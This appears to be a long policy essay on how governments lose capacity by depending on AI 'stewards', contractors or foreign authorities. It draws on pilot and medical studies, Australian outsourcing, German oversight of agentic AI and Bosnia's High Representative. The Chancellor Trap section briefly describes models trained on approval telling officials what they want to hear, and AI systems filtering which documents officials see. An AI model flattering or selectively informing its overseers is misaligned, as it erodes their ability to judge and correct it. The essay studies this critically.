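The studies of doctors measure whether people have lost a skill, while those of programmers measure whether people have failed to learn one. Researchers can detect a lost skill by testing the same people twice. They need a comparison group who learned without AI to detect a failure to learn, because a programmer who scores 50% has no earlier score to compare it with.

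Experience seems to matter too. Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Perhaps only the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the AI's drafts rather than just accept them. The Norwegian trial is a partial exception, since its less experienced doctors showed no measurable decline, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

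Under a steward, a failure to learn would therefore be harder to detect than a loss of skill. After two terms, every young official might have trained alongside the steward. They could all score the same on a test of flood management, and no one would know how much better they would have done had they trained without the steward. To find out, a country could train some officials without the steward from the start, or compare its officials with those of a country that had no steward.

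### Which flying skills fade

Airliners have flown themselves for most of each journey for decades, so studies of pilots can show the effects of longer reliance on automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use, introducing failures and grading their performance.

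The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*, Flight Safety Foundation). Casner told Inside Science that people keep hand-eye skills they have learned well, as they do with tying shoes or riding a bike, while cognitive skills require them to stop and think about the situation.

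Casner and colleagues also concluded that pilots may keep these cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation. If that is right, making officials follow and question a steward's decisions would help them keep some of their skills, even if they never took over from it. But the researchers studied only 16 pilots and had no test results from before the pilots began using automation, so the study can't show how much skill any of them had lost or why.

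In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had a larger group, 57 Airbus pilots, fly a simulated approach and landing from basic instrument readings, without computed guidance. The pilots' level of practice and training significantly affected how well they flew. This qualifies the comparison with riding a bike, since pilots may keep enough handling skill to land but still fly less precisely than colleagues who practise more.

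### Practising manual flight

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now advises airlines to plan for manual flying. Its advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) covers manual flight, managing automated systems, monitoring, and controlling an aircraft's energy (its combination of speed and height). The agency drafted the circular because of persistent "vulnerabilities" in how crews managed automation, according to Werfelman's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (2022). The draft encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand on regular flights, as AVweb reported in *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*.

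The circular only recommends practices, so an airline can decide how far to follow it. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from the World Economic Forum, argues that institutions should require people who oversee AI to practice regularly without it, because good intentions will not be enough. The experience of the Finnish firm, which encouraged training but did not enforce it, supports this.

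How well the practice works is less clear. Haslbeck and colleagues compared pilots who already differed in practice and training, and who may also have differed in other ways, such as age or the routes they fly. Neither their study nor Casner's randomly assigned some pilots to extra manual flying and compared them with the rest. Practice probably helps, but an airline can't use these studies to work out how many hours of manual flying its pilots need.

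Pilots may also practise the wrong skill. If Casner and colleagues are right, skill at handling the controls fades least. A pilot who flies by hand on a clear day, with the map display on, gets little practice at working out where the aircraft is or noticing that an instrument has failed. Officials could make the same mistake by rehearsing routine procedures while the steward still told them what was happening and what to do next.

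### What carries over to government

Some of this applies fairly directly to government. A water ministry could test its engineers on a simulated flood every year, without the steward's help, and retrain those who did badly. The tests should include the kind of thinking the pilots had trouble with, such as working out what is happening from incomplete readings.

Many decisions in government, unlike spotting an adenoma or writing code that runs, have no answer that an examiner could mark. Suppose a river is rising and an official can save a city by flooding farmland upstream. A simulator can test whether she knows how much water the fields would hold, but reasonable people will disagree about whether she should open the gates.

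Legal work is closer to this kind of judgement. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a study in which AI helped law students with well-defined tasks but was less useful, and possibly harmful, when it replaced careful reasoning. The tasks were more structured than much of what lawyers do, and the study does not show how years of reliance on AI would affect lawyers.

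These studies also mostly test people individually, while governing is a joint effort. When the Norwegian clinics switched off their AI, the nurses, equipment, appointment system and professional standards were still there. The official at the river would need forecasters to send her readings, a minister to approve the flooding and police to clear the farms, and each of them might pass an individual test without knowing whom to call.

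She would also need people to obey her. A pilot who switches off the autopilot is already in command, and the passengers have no say. But farmers can go to court or refuse to leave their land, and the police may hesitate to move them by force. If they have obeyed the steward for twenty years because its forecasts were nearly always right, they have no comparable reason to trust hers.

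## Public services that gave core work to contractors and to AI

The official at the river can't govern it alone, however well she does in a test. She depends on state capacity, which is a government's ability to make decisions and carry them out. This capacity has several parts, and a water ministry can lose any of them. The ministry needs staff who can run the gates today. It needs institutional memory, the knowledge that colleagues share but nobody has written down, such as which embankment leaks first. It needs records that people can find and read. If it buys forecasts from a company, it needs the power to direct that supplier, which takes someone who can write the contract, recognise bad work and find a replacement. It also has to keep recruiting successors, or it will lose the other parts when the present staff retire.

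No government has handed all of this to an AI, but some have handed parts of it to contractors. Australia is a useful case because its government counted much of the work it had outsourced, decided it had outsourced too much, and has published figures on bringing the work back in-house.

### Australia's external workforce

In 2021-22, 112 Australian government agencies paid A$20.8 billion for outside labour equal to 53,911 full-time workers, according to the Department of Finance's first Audit of Employment, published in May 2023. The agencies employed 144,271 public servants, so outsiders made up more than a quarter of the combined workforce. They included consultants, specialist contractors, temporary staff from labour-hire firms, and employees of companies that provided a whole service, such as cleaning or security.

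A staffing cap helped to create this workforce, according to the Department of Finance's *Report on the 2023-24 Audit of Employment* (2025). The previous government limited the number of public servants, but the official count left out anyone paid through a third party. An agency with money but no spare posts could therefore buy the work from outside. The department's phrase "shadow workforce" calls for some caution, because the department now serves that government's opponents. Still, the cap gave agencies a clear incentive to outsource, which could weaken the public service even if nobody intended it.

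The records were poor too. In the first audit, agencies could match only half of their spending on external labour to a type of work. Some reported spending but no workers, and others reported workers but no spending. A government that doesn't know exactly what work it has given away will struggle to take it back. The Finnish accountants had a similar problem, since they couldn't list everything their program did. By the second audit, which covered 2023-24, agencies could match 93% of this spending.

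The second audit found 21,970 external workers, who cost A$6.0 billion, or one in every 16 dollars of the agencies' running costs. Just over half of that money went on IT and project management. The first audit, two years earlier, counted more than twice as many external workers, but the second left out companies that provide whole services, and the department says that the two counts are not directly comparable.

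### Bringing core work back in house

In October 2023, the government announced its remedy, the Australian Public Service Commission's *APS Strategic Commissioning Framework*, which requires public servants to do the core work of the Australian Public Service (APS), with limited exceptions. The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the APS Strategic Commissioning Framework* lists functions that agencies must not outsource, including drafting laws, preparing cabinet submissions and leading policy development. Agencies should also bring other work back in-house, such as running programs, administering grants and managing contracts. The inclusion of contract management suggests that some agencies had been paying contractors to supervise other contractors, an arrangement that can quickly leave an agency unable to direct its suppliers.

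The Australian Public Service Commission (2023) warned agencies in its guidance that results would take time. According to the Commission's *Accountability, monitoring and reporting*, agency heads decide what else counts as core work and how quickly they can bring it back without putting services at risk. Agencies did not have to take over any service on a fixed date, whereas a country whose voters let a steward's mandate lapse might have to.

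For 2024-25, the first year, agencies aimed to cut A$527.6 million from what they paid suppliers for core work. They reported cuts of A$542.3 million, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *2025 Public Update* (2025). Progress varied a good deal with the type of work. These are some of the larger categories, leaving out Defence:

| Type of work | Target (A$ million) | Reported cut (A$ million) | Share of target |
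|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and parliamentary | 11.7 | 5.7 | 49% |
| Project management | 38.4 | 24.7 | 64% |
| Accounting and finance | 24.9 | 19.4 | 78% |
| Service delivery | 34.7 | 37.5 | 108% |
| IT and digital | 49.0 | 73.0 | 149% |
| Data and research | 12.9 | 24.4 | 189% |

The overall result is less impressive than it looks. Defence accounts for A$308 million, more than half of the total. It reported meeting its target exactly, but could not break the money down by type of work. The tax office beat its target of A$32 million by A$48.5 million. The other agencies together reached 82% of their targets, and 27 of the 75 agencies with targets achieved 60% or less. The Commission did not check the agencies' figures and advises caution in drawing conclusions from them.

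Agencies could also report less outsourcing of core work by no longer classifying the work as core, even if the same contractors kept doing it. Between 2024-25 and 2025-26, the number of agencies that outsourced some core IT work fell from 55 to 43, but the number that counted any of their IT work as core also fell, from 67 to 59. Some agencies may have had good reasons to narrow their definitions, and the totals don't show how much of the improvement came from this.

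The cost of the rebuilding is also unclear. The Commission does not count the cuts as savings, because an agency that drops a supplier still has to pay for the work, for instance by hiring and training employees. The government claims to have saved A$5.3 billion in its first term, but that figure combines savings on external labour with savings on other non-wage expenses.

### The work that stayed outside

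Agencies that missed their targets most often blamed an inability to recruit. Others needed technical skills that were in demand elsewhere, or kept temporary staff on while they looked for permanent ones. Recruiting successors was thus the hardest part of rebuilding state capacity, even though the government had money, political will and a list of the work it wanted back.

By late 2025, 62 of 105 agencies said they outsourced little or no core work, up from 28 a year earlier. Only 40 set targets for 2025-26. These totalled A$438.9 million, 86% of it from Defence.

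The government then dropped the targets. The Canberra Times reported the change in July 2026, in an article that the Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU) republished as *Union slams 'letting agencies off the hook' as labour hire contracts soar*. The union complained that agencies were being allowed to "mark their own homework". The Commission told the newspaper that the framework had succeeded and that targets become less effective over time. But government spending on contracts for temporary staff had risen by nearly 52% in a year, from A$2.33 billion to A$3.53 billion, and about 1,800 people in the tax office's call centres still worked for private companies.

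The Commission replied that the framework was never meant to end all outsourcing. The two sides may be discussing different things, since the contract figures cover all temporary staff while the framework covers only core work. Still, a rise that large would be surprising if the public service had largely finished taking its work back.

Dependence on contractors looks especially hard to reduce in IT. Agencies reported cutting their spending on outsourced core IT by far more than they had planned, yet spending on temporary IT staff nearly tripled between 2022-23 and 2025-26. The newspaper attributes the boom in contracting to slow government hiring. If so, agencies hire contractors because they can't fill permanent posts fast enough, and each contractor makes filling the post less urgent. This resembles the loop at the Finnish firm, where relying on the program removed the reason to train.

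### Hiring people who already knew the work

Australia recovered some capacity in only a few years. The Department of Finance says the government converted 11,800 external roles during its first term. Nearly every agency recruited people with skills it particularly needed, and 69% arranged for external workers to pass on their knowledge to employees. An evaluation of the government's wider reform programme, summarised on the *Australian Public Service Commission* page of APO, an online library of policy research, reported improvements in public service capability.

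This was possible because people had been doing the work all along. Someone who spends five years maintaining a benefits database for a contractor knows how to maintain it. The agency can offer her a job, pay her to train someone else, or hire someone similar from another company. Much of the capacity that Australia's public service lost had moved to other employers in the country.

The case therefore supports limited optimism, because a state can rebuild its capacity as long as there are capable people to hire. If an AI steward has managed the country's rivers for twenty years, there may be no river engineers left, since private firms will have had no more reason than the ministry to employ them. The country could hire from abroad, but only if other countries haven't also handed river management to AI stewards.

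Even this optimism rests on rough measures. A fall in payments to suppliers doesn't show that the employees who took over can do the work well. An agency could reach its target by hiring its own contractors, overloading its existing staff, or quietly doing less. Someone would have to test whether capacity had returned, for example by giving a team the job that consultants used to do and comparing the results.

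### AI agents in government offices

Governments first used AI for much narrower work than a steward's, such as sorting applications or checking forms. AI agents can take on more of the work because they can carry out several steps of a task without waiting for instructions. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether public bodies were ready to supervise such agents. They interviewed six German officials from six federal, state and local agencies.

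Most of the oversight they heard about took place before a system went into use. A project team would go to the data protection or security unit for approval, and go back if it added a feature or a new kind of data. Officials didn't generally think of oversight as continuing after that. This works tolerably for software that does the same thing every day, but an AI agent may take thousands of different actions between approvals.

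Outside the specialist digital units, few staff had the skills to supervise an AI system. Staff also had heavy workloads and tended to see extra duties, such as checking a tool's output, as a burden. The Finnish accountants stopped checking their program's reports for similar reasons. Well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it, and few of the organisations had rules specific to AI. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that designers include a way for people to step in when automated oversight is not enough. If the officials are right about how their agencies behave, the law would probably also have to require this.

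Six interviews are too few to support conclusions about the German state as a whole, or about other states. The officials had also all taken a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they may have been more alert to these problems than most of their colleagues.

### How people react to a state that depends on AI

If people dislike depending on AI, they might stop their government from relying on it too much. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how members of the public react to the idea of depending on AI. The paper warns of "failure by success", in which AI improves public services, governments use more of it, and the loss of control becomes obvious only later.

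In a survey whose hypotheses and analysis plan were published beforehand, 1,198 people in the UK each read three descriptions of government work, on tax returns, welfare benefits and bail decisions. The version they saw was chosen at random. In one version, officials did the work. In another, an AI system helped do it faster and more cheaply. The remaining versions described the same improvements in speed and cost but added one of three warnings: that the state could no longer manage without the AI, that people could hardly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could tell how it reached them.

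When the description included no warning, the AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. People liked the faster service, but they also felt they were losing control. On a seven-point scale of that feeling, the average was 4.14 when officials did the work, about 4.5 when the AI helped, and 5.43 when the description warned of dependence. With human officials, 45.4% of people scored above the middle of the scale, compared with 81.6% with the dependence warning.

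That warning also pushed trust below its level under human officials, even though people had just read about the benefits. Depending on the warning, 66% to 71% of those who saw one wanted the state to use less AI. Telling people about irreversible dependence therefore seems to lower their support.

It is less clear that dependence itself bothered them. According to the warning about tax returns, the authority had laid off many of its auditors. When the AI made systematic errors on the returns of self-employed people, nobody left had the expertise to find the cause. Experts warned that the state had become "dangerously dependent" on a system that someone might manipulate. A reader could object to the errors or the layoffs without having a view on whether the arrangement was reversible.

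The other warnings had almost identical effects, with averages of 5.36 and 5.43 on the scale of lost control. People may mind all three problems equally, or any alarming paragraph about AI in government might have had the same effect. To isolate the effect of dependence, a survey would need two descriptions of an AI that worked perfectly, one with trained officials in reserve and one without.

The participants were also judging imaginary services in a survey that took about six and a half minutes. Wuttke and colleagues asked whether the state should use more AI or less, which is an easier question than whether to switch off an AI the state can't do without. In a pre-test with 301 other people, those who read the dependence warning were much more likely to agree that the government could no longer function without AI. Someone who believes that may resent the AI and still vote to keep it. A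 warning would probably help most before a steward's first term, when refusing the AI would still cause little disruption.

### The Chancellor Trap

The people in the survey at least knew that an AI was involved. *The Chancellor Trap* warns that officials who lose power to the system that prepares their decisions might not notice, because they would still sign everything. The paper bases its argument on three episodes in Chinese history.

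Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest came to fear him. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to send military orders quickly. The eunuchs came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep power for himself, but this left him with more paperwork than he could handle. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could write his own reply in red ink, but approving the slip was much easier.

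Each episode has a rough counterpart in AI. Developers train many models on human approval, which can teach a model to tell officials what they want to hear. A search system chooses which documents an official sees, and she cannot easily tell what it left out. AI can also write the first draft of a decision. She only has to sign the draft to accept it, but to reject it she must go back to the evidence and work out her own answer. If she overrules the system and is wrong, she takes the blame, whereas if she follows it she can point to its good record.

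The drafting comparison is the most convincing of the three because it holds even if the chancellor was honest. Even with loyal secretaries and excellent proposals, the emperor would have lost practice at answering for himself. An AI steward could weaken a minister in the same way.

The paper also includes a statistical test, which is much less convincing. It covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 observations, one per country per year after a one-year lag. It compares each country's United Nations score for online public services with its entries in the AI Incident Database, a public list of cases in which AI caused harm or controversy. When a country's score rose, the database was less likely to include any incident from that country the following year. The paper attributes this to digital administrations dealing with failures internally, so that fewer become public.

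The link is weak, and in the main analysis it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. It is significant in a second analysis, but that one uses only 48 observations from six countries. The UN publishes its score every two years, so the yearly data contain fewer real changes than observations. The score also had no clear relation to incidents per head.

Even a stronger link would not settle whether the Chancellor Trap is real, because the data don't measure who holds power. The database includes failures by private companies, which have nothing to do with how ministers reach decisions. It also doesn't show whether a government has fewer failures or hides them, as the paper acknowledges. The statistics are compatible with the trap but give little reason to believe in it.

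Scandals in the Netherlands and Australia are better evidence. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Case officers could in theory review each file, but in practice a family could hardly ever escape the fraud label. In Australia, the automated Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to people on welfare and left them to prove the debts wrong. Both countries have very high UN scores for digital government, and in both the harm built up for a long time before it became a major public issue.

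Officials deferred to a machine in these cases, which also show that such deference can end. A parliamentary committee investigated the Dutch scandal, and a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, investigated Robodebt. People outside the system could still obtain and understand the records and explain what had gone wrong. A country that had lost its state capacity would find it much harder to staff such an inquiry.

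The paper's remedies also depend on having capable people. It proposes that AI systems list the documents they found but left out, with reasons. Officials would have to wait and examine the evidence before approving a high-stakes decision, and would receive a written case against the system's recommendation. A safety team independent of the system's developers could block its release. These measures are sensible, and some would also help voters see that alternatives exist. But an official who has never managed a flood could fail to recognise an important document in the list of excluded ones.

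## Bosnia's High Representative, an office still open after thirty years

Politicians can come to depend on an outside authority without losing any skills. If somebody else will make the unpopular decisions, politicians never have to build a coalition for them or take the blame. Critics have argued for more than twenty years that this happened in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where a foreign diplomat, the High Representative, can impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. The governments that set up the Office of the High Representative (OHR) expected it to be temporary, but it has lasted more than thirty years. As of December 2026, those governments can't agree on who should run it.

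### From mediator to lawmaker

The Dayton peace agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, left a weak central state above two largely self-governing "entities": Republika Srpska, which Serbs dominate, and the Federation, which Bosniaks (who are mostly Muslim) and Croats share. Dayton also created the High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. As Knaus and Martin (2003) recount in *Travails of the European Raj*, the High Representative was at first a mediator who could not impose anything and commanded neither troops nor police. For two years wartime leaders frustrated the new institutions, and the office could do little to stop them. Knaus and Martin, who ran a research institute in Berlin and Sarajevo, are critics of what came next.

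In May 1997 the Peace Implementation Council (PIC), the governments and international bodies that oversee the office, let the High Representative act against broadcasts that incited violence. Peacekeepers seized the Bosnian Serb television transmitters, and the seizure worked surprisingly well. At a meeting in Bonn that December, the PIC gave the High Representative the power to impose laws and remove officials, and it extended the mandate indefinitely. No independent body could hear appeals against the use of these "Bonn powers". The office answered only to the PIC, but it also chaired the PIC and normally drafted its reports.

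High Representatives used the powers 31 times in 1998, 54 times in 2001 and 153 times in 2002. By Knaus and Martin's count, Carlos Westendorp imposed about four decisions a month, his successor Wolfgang Petritsch about 12, and Paddy Ashdown, who arrived in May 2002, about 14. The monthly and yearly figures are hard to reconcile, since Petritsch's rate would come to about 144 decisions a year and the total for 2001 was only 54. Use of the powers grew a lot, though probably less steadily than the monthly averages suggest.

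In 1998 the office mostly dealt with specific threats to the peace, but by 2002 it was dealing with procurement scandals and inefficient tax collection. Its reform of the courts shows how it came to act for convenience. In 2000 it set up a review to find corrupt or biased judges. The review relied on public complaints and required some proof, and by 2002 it had led to only six dismissals nationwide. The office then made every judge and prosecutor resign and reapply, even those who had passed the earlier review and been promised life tenure.

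### Why compromise stopped paying

Petritsch saw the danger of dependence early. In March 2000 he said he wanted to convince Bosnians "that this is their country, these are their problems", and that foreigners could help but could not solve the problems for them. Yet on the day after the general election that November, his office imposed ten laws, on subjects from the court system to weights and measures. The election had brought in the Alliance for Change, a coalition of moderate parties with foreign support. The old justification for decrees, that nationalist governments would never pass the laws, no longer applied.

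Important parties in the new coalition wanted the decrees to continue. They told the office they would form a government only if the office took charge of some of the most controversial social and economic policies. One party wrote that it would join only if the office agreed to punish anyone who obstructed change. A senior official at the office complained in an email that "local parties try to instrumentalise us against their opponents". A newspaper commentator wrote approvingly that Petritsch was lucky to need no coalitions or consensus.

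Suppose a party leader privately favours a law that would help the whole country but annoy many of her own voters. If she votes for it, a rival will accuse her of selling out. If she refuses and the High Representative imposes it, she gets the law and can still denounce it. Refusing is her better choice whenever she expects him to step in, and each law he imposes gives her more reason to expect it. Ashdown told parliament in December 2002, "The less you reform, the more I will have to." He meant this as a warning, but it gave politicians who wanted reform without the blame a reason to keep refusing.

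Unlike the Finnish accountants, this party leader has not lost her skills and could negotiate the law if she had to. But after ten years of such choices, her party may have few people left who have ever made a deal with the other side and defended it to their own voters.

The evidence for this account is only suggestive, and consists mainly of what some parties said and did while forming one government. The rising number of decrees doesn't prove it, because the office imposed its ten laws before the new government had a chance to act, so some of the increase came from the office's impatience. Some Bosnian politicians also resented the arrangement. Zlatko Lagumdžija, who chaired the central government, protested in October 2001 that local authorities should not have to take responsibility for the failures of international organisations. He asked for clear measures that would show when Bosnia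 had become a "normal" country, and the PIC took more than six years to produce them.

### Schwarz-Schilling steps back

Christian Schwarz-Schilling, a former German minister who succeeded Ashdown in early 2006, said he would use the Bonn powers sparingly and leave Bosnian politicians to govern. In June 2006 the PIC announced that it planned to close the office a year later.

The politicians did not respond by compromising. A package of constitutional reforms had already fallen two votes short in parliament that April. In the campaign for the October elections, Milorad Dodik, the prime minister of Republika Srpska, talked of a referendum on independence, while the Bosniak politician Haris Silajdžić attacked the entity's right to exist. Talks on police reform stalled. In February 2007 the PIC put off the closure by a year, and Schwarz-Schilling left that summer. Within months, his successor,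 Miroslav Lajčák, was imposing decisions again.

Dependence could explain this episode, but so could disagreements too deep for compromise, with or without a High Representative, and both explanations fit equally well. On the first, politicians who had relied on decrees for eight years needed more than a year and a half to learn to do without them, and they may have guessed, correctly, that the decrees would return. The PIC had set a date and then moved it because the country did not look ready. In February 2008 it replaced the date with a list of conditions.

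### The 5+2 agenda

The list, OHR's *Agenda 5+2*, contains five objectives that the Bosnian authorities must deliver and two further conditions. Christian Schmidt, the German politician who became High Representative in 2021, described the state of the five objectives in OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (May 2026). The table also covers the two conditions.

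| Requirement | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Divide state property between levels of government | Unmet, with no progress |
| Settle the ownership of defence property | Unmet, and tied up with the wider property dispute |
| Complete the Brčko award, which made one contested town a self-governing district | Generally positive trend, but still open |
| Make the state's finances sustainable | Fragile, with the state on temporary financing for most of 2025 and again from January 2026 |
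| Entrench the rule of law | Unmet, with major court laws stalled |
| Sign a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the EU | Met in June 2008 |
| Receive a positive assessment from the PIC, based on full compliance with Dayton | Unmet |

One clear success in eighteen years is a poor record. Temporary authorities elsewhere have met their exit conditions, including a financial control board in Washington. Part of the trouble in Bosnia is that the requirements have grown. Knaus and Martin complained as early as 2003 of "moving goalposts", with a new reason for keeping the office each time a problem was solved. The 5+2 agenda was supposed to stop this. Under it, Bosnia could demonstrate the rule of law by adopting a war crimes strategy, a law on aliens and asylum, and a strategy for the justice sector, and it had adopted all three by the end of 2008. In 2026, Schmidt instead measured this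 objective by two other laws that parliament had not passed, politicians' defiance of the Constitutional Court, and corruption.

These are serious problems, and entrenching the rule of law surely takes more than three documents. But people have little reason to work towards an exit condition if it expands once they meet the original terms.

### How opponents keep the conditions unmet

State property is the hardest of the objectives. The Constitutional Court has ruled that only a national law can divide it, but the authorities in Republika Srpska reject the court's rulings on this. In November 2025 a group of legislators proposed a law that would make the central state the owner of all such property, while letting lower levels of government use or own what they needed for their work. The parties from Republika Srpska and the main Croat party rejected it. A ban on disposing of state property,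 which Ashdown imposed as a temporary measure in 2005, still holds up roads, mines and power projects. The Federation suffers most because its authorities try to obey the ban, while those in Republika Srpska openly ignore it.

Opponents have several other ways to block progress. The upper house of parliament can't meet unless a majority of the members from each of the three main peoples attend, so one group can stop all legislation by staying away. By April 2026, everything the lower house had recently passed was waiting in the upper house. Bosnia's politicians have adopted the national budget on time in only five of 25 years. For nearly three years, Republika Srpska has also blocked regular adjustments to each entity's share of tax revenue, which has cost the Federation about 120 million marks (€60 million). A permanent formula for those shares is part of the fourth objective.

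Leaders who detest the High Representative still block the conditions for closing his office, because most of those conditions would strengthen a central state that they want to weaken or leave. Schmidt argued that they stall national institutions to show that Bosnia is not viable.

The agenda gives their rivals a bad incentive too. A Bosniak politician who fears what Republika Srpska would do without the High Representative has a reason to insist on a property law that the other side will never accept. There is no proof that anyone has done this deliberately. Still, an exit condition that needs everyone's consent lets any one party keep the office open, whether or not that party likes the office. Under an AI steward, a party that wanted the mandate renewed could cut the budget for training water engineers and then point out that the country was not ready.

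The office has also protected politicians from the consequences of their deadlock. In June 2022 Schmidt decreed that national institutions would keep receiving temporary financing when there was no budget. In July 2025, when a debt owed by Republika Srpska left national institutions exposed to the creditor, he set aside road-toll revenue to pay the debt and gave the Federation an equal amount for its roads. Both decisions probably prevented harm, but they also spared politicians a crisis that might have forced them to negotiate. The financing decree can't have caused the budget deadlock, though, because no budget has passed on time since the one for 2017.

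Some Bosnians still want the office to solve their problems for them, more than 25 years after Petritsch, as High Representative, told Bosnians that these problems were their own. Schmidt reported renewed calls in early 2026 for the High Representative to use his powers to unblock investment, while mayors in the Federation complained that they were losing building permits and revenue because of the property dispute.

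### A two-week appointment that has lasted five months

Schmidt left at the end of June 2026, under American pressure, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Britanski lord i Carl Bildt predlažu novi pristup za BiH* (2026). *The Legacy of Christian Schmidt* (2026), from the Hungarian foreign-policy institute HIIA, suggests that his removal was part of a wider deal between the Trump administration and the leaders of Republika Srpska. He had hoped to complete the 5+2 agenda and close the office before he left, according to OHR's *Christian Schmidt concludes his mandate as High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina*, which adds that the office's work "remains essential".

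The governments on the PIC could not agree on a successor. The Daily Sabah opinion piece *International community shouldn't experiment with Bosnia* (2026) listed Antonio Zanardi Landi, an Italian diplomat who reportedly had Washington's support, among the front-runners. Rathfelder (2026) reported in *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt* that France, Germany and Britain turned down the American favourite and that the United States threatened consequences. On 30 June the PIC's ambassadors named Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting head. He was supposed to serve until 14 July at the latest, according to Mavrak's *Schmidt odlazi, Amerikanac od 1. srpnja privremeno na čelu OHR-a* (2026).

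On 14 July the ambassadors again failed to agree and let Crishock stay on until they could. He was still in office on 2 December, when he told reporters after a two-day PIC meeting that consultations were continuing, according to Federalna's *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a* (2026). He also said that only parliament could settle the property question and called this an urgent obligation.

Crishock's two-week appointment has lasted five months because the PIC's members disagreed, and the rule was that he would stay if they did. Dependence can't explain it, since nobody had come to rely on Crishock himself. The High Representative's mandate has worked in much the same way since 1997, because it continues unless the PIC ends it. A renewable mandate for an AI steward would instead lapse unless renewed, but a legislature that couldn't agree on a fallback would be strongly tempted to pass one short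 extension after another.

The dispute is partly about whether the office should exist in its present form. Germany, France and Britain have argued for a strong High Representative who can use the Bonn powers when necessary. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said in July that the office's success would be "measured by the day it is no longer needed", but that until then it remained a pillar of stability. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina*, she also said that the EU wanted a European candidate. Washington has become impatient with the office, which it sees as an obstacle to Bosnian sovereignty.

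Former High Representatives also disagree about whether Bosnia still needs international supervision. Petritsch, who once imposed so many decrees, now argues alongside Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, that it needs a credible European future instead. Valentin Inzko, who served from 2009 to 2021, told Jaušovec (2026), in *Bosna še vedno potrebuje mednarodno prisotnost*, that the country still needs an international presence. In Tageblatt's *Das Land braucht weiterhin eine Art Schiedsrichter* (2026), Schmidt similarly called for "a kind of referee" as he left office.

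### Lord Geidt's last High Representative

In October 2026 Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords who had advised the first two High Representatives, proposed keeping the office open only to prepare for its closure. According to Federalna's *Britanski parlamentarac* (2026), foreign ministers on the PIC would meet and narrow the mandate to negotiating how Bosnia should work without a High Representative. They would appoint someone acceptable to both Washington and the Europeans, who would use the Bonn powers only towards that end. The plan also has a clear deadline, according to the headline of Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). Bildt has backed the idea.

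Geidt states the dependence claim more bluntly than Petritsch did in 2000, saying that the protectorate has entrenched a culture in which responsibility always belongs to somebody else. In his view, many Bosnian politicians behave provocatively because the High Representative's powers protect them from the consequences. He doesn't excuse them, and he thinks simply letting the office wither would leave a vacuum for entrenched local interests and outside powers to exploit.

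With a deadline, nobody could keep the office open just by refusing to meet a condition, as they can under the 5+2 agenda. But leaders who expect to do better after the closure could wait instead of negotiating, and the PIC would have to stick to the date, which it failed to do in 2007. If the talks failed, the last High Representative would have to decide whether to impose a settlement using the Bonn powers. That would leave Bosnia with one more arrangement that its own politicians had not agreed to and might abandon once nobody was left to enforce it.

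Schmidt's report gives some reason to worry about this. He wrote that Bosnia made considerable progress building national institutions in the first decades after the war, but that this momentum has ended and the institutions are slowly decaying. Leaders in Republika Srpska call for a return to the "original Dayton", by which they mean undoing the reforms since 1995. Some of those reforms came from agreement and others from decrees, so their decay doesn't prove that imposed institutions are weaker. But politicians who never had to argue for an institution have less reason to defend it.

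### Is the constitution to blame instead?

Many people would attribute the office's long life to the deadlock Bosnia's constitution produces, rather than to dependence. The Dayton agreement stopped a war by giving each side ways to block the others, and the sides still disagree about whether Bosnia should be one country. On this view, politicians would be just as stubborn if the High Representative had never had any powers.

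The history mostly supports this. Wartime leaders were obstructing the new institutions before the Bonn powers existed, when they had nobody to pass the hard decisions to. Schwarz-Schilling's restraint did not produce compromise. The decade before Schmidt arrived was a longer test. *Odlazak Nijemca koji je trajno promijenio BiH* (Hadzovic, 2026) reports that his term saw the heaviest use of the powers in fifteen years, so High Representatives had used them less in that decade, and Bosnia still did not complete the agenda. Schmidt also reported that the outside powers had recently tried to give local leaders more room, but that those leaders had stayed entrenched.

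None of these tests is conclusive, because the High Representative kept his powers throughout. Even if he did not act this year, a party leader could still wait in the hope that he would act next year. Only closing the office would show what politicians do when they are sure nobody will step in, and the PIC has been unwilling to take that risk.

Schmidt himself blamed some of Bosnia's leaders rather than the constitution. He wrote that the Dayton system could work well enough "if there were the will to make it work", but that they cared more about controlling institutions than about compromise. The Brčko district offers some support for his view. In March 2026 its leaders, from Serb, Croat and Bosniak parties, jointly promised to solve the district's problems themselves through dialogue and agreement. Brčko also has an international supervisor, who brought its leaders together in October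 2025 and helped them settle most of their disputes over two laws on public administration. Ethnic division evidently doesn't make agreement impossible. But Brčko has a single government, while the rest of the country is divided into two entities, so someone who blames the constitution would also expect Brčko to do better.

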